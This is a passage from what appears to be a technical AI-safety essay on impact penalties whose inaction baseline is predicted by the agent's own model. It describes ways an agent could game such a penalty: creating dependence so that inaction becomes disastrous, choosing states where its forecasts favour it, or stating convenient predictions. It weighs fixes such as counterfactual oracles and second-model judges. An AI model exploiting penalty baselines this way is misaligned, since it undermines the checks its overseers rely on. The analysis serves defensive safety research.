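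The penalty for a set-up also depends on how well the model predicts people. Suppose an agent takes over a hospital's scheduling, and the staff gradually forget how to do it by hand. After a year, there would be chaos if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalised for smaller failures. A rollout from the first day would penalise the agent for creating this dependence only if the model predicted that the staff would lose the skill.

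This can happen without the agent intending to escape the penalty. A planner that adds up rewards and penalties over many steps will prefer situations where inaction is disastrous whenever they increase its total, and an agent may create one just by doing an ordinary task, such as driving to work. The evidence consists of worked examples and the formulas themselves. No published experiment seems to have tested whether trained agents seek out such situations.

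A better default than the noop would help. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline in which the car follows the road, but say this is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues think that experts could design safe defaults for some tasks, but that this would take a lot of time.

The agent could instead choose a plan for a whole stretch of time and compare it with inaction over the same stretch, an option Naiff and Goel discuss. With a parked car as the baseline, a careful drive then gets no penalty, and a drive that spills coffee gets a penalty of 1. But the agent again has a reason to undo its own effects within the stretch, and the comparison misses anything that happens after the stretch ends.

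### Training the predictor on accuracy alone

Designers can keep the penalty from influencing the forecast by training the predictor only for accuracy, by scoring it only on forecasts that nobody used, or by having another model make the forecast. None of these methods addresses a baseline that is accurate but still favours the agent.

| Source of the favourable baseline | Accuracy-only training | Scoring unused answers | Another model |
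|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses favourable states | Remains | Remains, but scored errors shrink | Reduced until the agent learns the other model's errors |
| Penalty trains the predictor | Closed if the predictor shares nothing with the policy | Closed on the same condition | Closed if the penalty doesn't train it |
| Agent states a convenient answer | Closed only if accuracy alone earns reward | Closed if the penalty uses only these answers | Mostly closed |
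| Agent makes inaction disastrous | Remains | Remains | Remains |

The simplest step is to block the gradient. When the training program updates the policy, it treats the forecast of inaction as a fixed number, so the penalty can't change the world model. This sets w to 0 in the formula, and the best b is then 0 wherever there is any noop data. Where there is none, the model can still be wrong, but the penalty no longer pushes the error in the agent's favour. The predictor also has to be a separate network, because policy updates would otherwise change it through shared parts.

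Blocking the gradient doesn't stop the agent from choosing states where its mispredictions favour it, or developers from choosing agents whose mispredictions do. If the agent is a language model that states its prediction, reinforcement learning can also reward a statement that lowers the penalty, even when no gradient passes through the penalty. The designers then have to score the statement only for accuracy.

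*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives some reason to think that this can work. Models predicted whether a given edit to a prompt would change their final answer, which anyone can check by running the edited prompt. Reinforcement learning on such questions improved the skill overall in three open-weight models. Further tests suggested that the models had become better at predicting behaviour without gaining special access to the causes of their answers, which a baseline predictor doesn't need. But most events that an impact penalty covers can't be rerun as easily as a prompt.

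### Scoring answers that nobody used

Accuracy can be a bad target if the forecast influences the outcome. Suppose the predictor forecasts that an idle agent would have been given access to a server, and staff grant the access because they read the forecast. The forecast then comes true because it was made, so a predictor that seeks high scores would have a reason to make such forecasts.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle to remove that reason. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, which they call erasures, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. On all other occasions people read the answer, and the oracle gets nothing. Its reward is

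I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true outcome, o is the answer, and S is a proper scoring rule, one whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected outcome. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is an example. The answer earns something only when it can't affect the world, so the oracle does best by predicting the outcome in a world where nobody reads it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the arrangement as a coin toss between two modes, each of which cuts one link: from the answer to the world, or from the answer's correctness to the reward.

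Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies whose profits, with no published forecast, ran from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned only from erasures, and its error on them fell to zero. It therefore predicted 6 for a company that would earn 6 with no published forecast, and the profit after publication was 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A predictor scored on published forecasts would have moved towards 10.5.

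When an oracle is scored on its forecasts for an impact penalty, its answer must be hidden and the agent must also stay idle, because the oracle is predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing. Random idle periods can meet both requirements. During these periods, the designers keep the forecast out of the penalty and compare it with what happened. At all other times, the penalty uses the forecast and the oracle receives no reward.

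Predicting what would happen if the agent were forced to be idle already removes most of the forecast's influence on the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) explains why with a forecast of Covid cases. If a forecast of many cases leads to social distancing and so to few cases, while a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and so to many, no single forecast can be right. Separate forecasts for a world with distancing and a world without it can both be right, because they affect cases only through the choice of policy. A forecast of what follows a noop has the same advantage as long as it affects the world only through the agent's action, which is no longer the case if the staff can read it.

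Armstrong and O'Rourke require that the oracle be unable to manipulate the scoring system. They also require that the designers not respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle and using its answer, because the first oracle would then predict a world shaped by the second oracle's answer. For an impact penalty, the second requirement would rule out ending an idle period early because another predictor had forecast damage.

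*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that an incentive to manipulate can return if the predictor's objective extends beyond its score on the current question. Such a predictor might give an answer that scores poorly if doing so would make the world easier to predict later.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Someone who reads an answer is not in the world where nobody reads it, so an answer about that world may be useless for deciding what to do. This objection is serious for counterfactual oracles used as advisers, but weaker for impact penalties, which require a prediction about a world that didn't happen anyway. The scored idle periods do need to resemble that world, and they may not if the staff know that the agent is only pausing.

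*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which the erasures take place only in the model that the oracle uses for planning, so nobody has to withhold real answers. For a self-predicted baseline, this loses the main benefit of real erasures, because no real idle period would ever test the forecast.

### Asking another model

If a second model predicts the baseline, the agent can't skew the prediction in its own favour. The results of Khullar and colleagues support this, since the bias largely disappeared when the rater had not produced the action. Even the same model may do better in a new conversation that presents the action as a user's. A second model needs to be capable, though. Howe and Carroll first tried Llama 3 8B as a judge of motivated reasoning, but disagreed with a large proportion of its verdicts.

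Computing the penalty with a second model also makes it harder for the agent to choose favourable states, at least initially. If the agent plans with its own model and picks the best of ten states, it gains only 1.5·ρ standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. It gains nothing on average if the errors are unrelated, and 1.2 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.8. Wang and colleagues warn that models with shared data and representations tend to fail together, and two language models trained on much the same text could easily both predict that staff would have granted the access anyway.

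The advantage fades if the agent trains against the second model's penalties, because it learns where they are low and its gain rises back towards 1.5. Designers could replace the second model from time to time. But a penalty that relies on different forecasts from the agent's plan has another drawback. In the off-switch example, the agent was sure of being shut down, but the penalty counted only a 20% chance of it.
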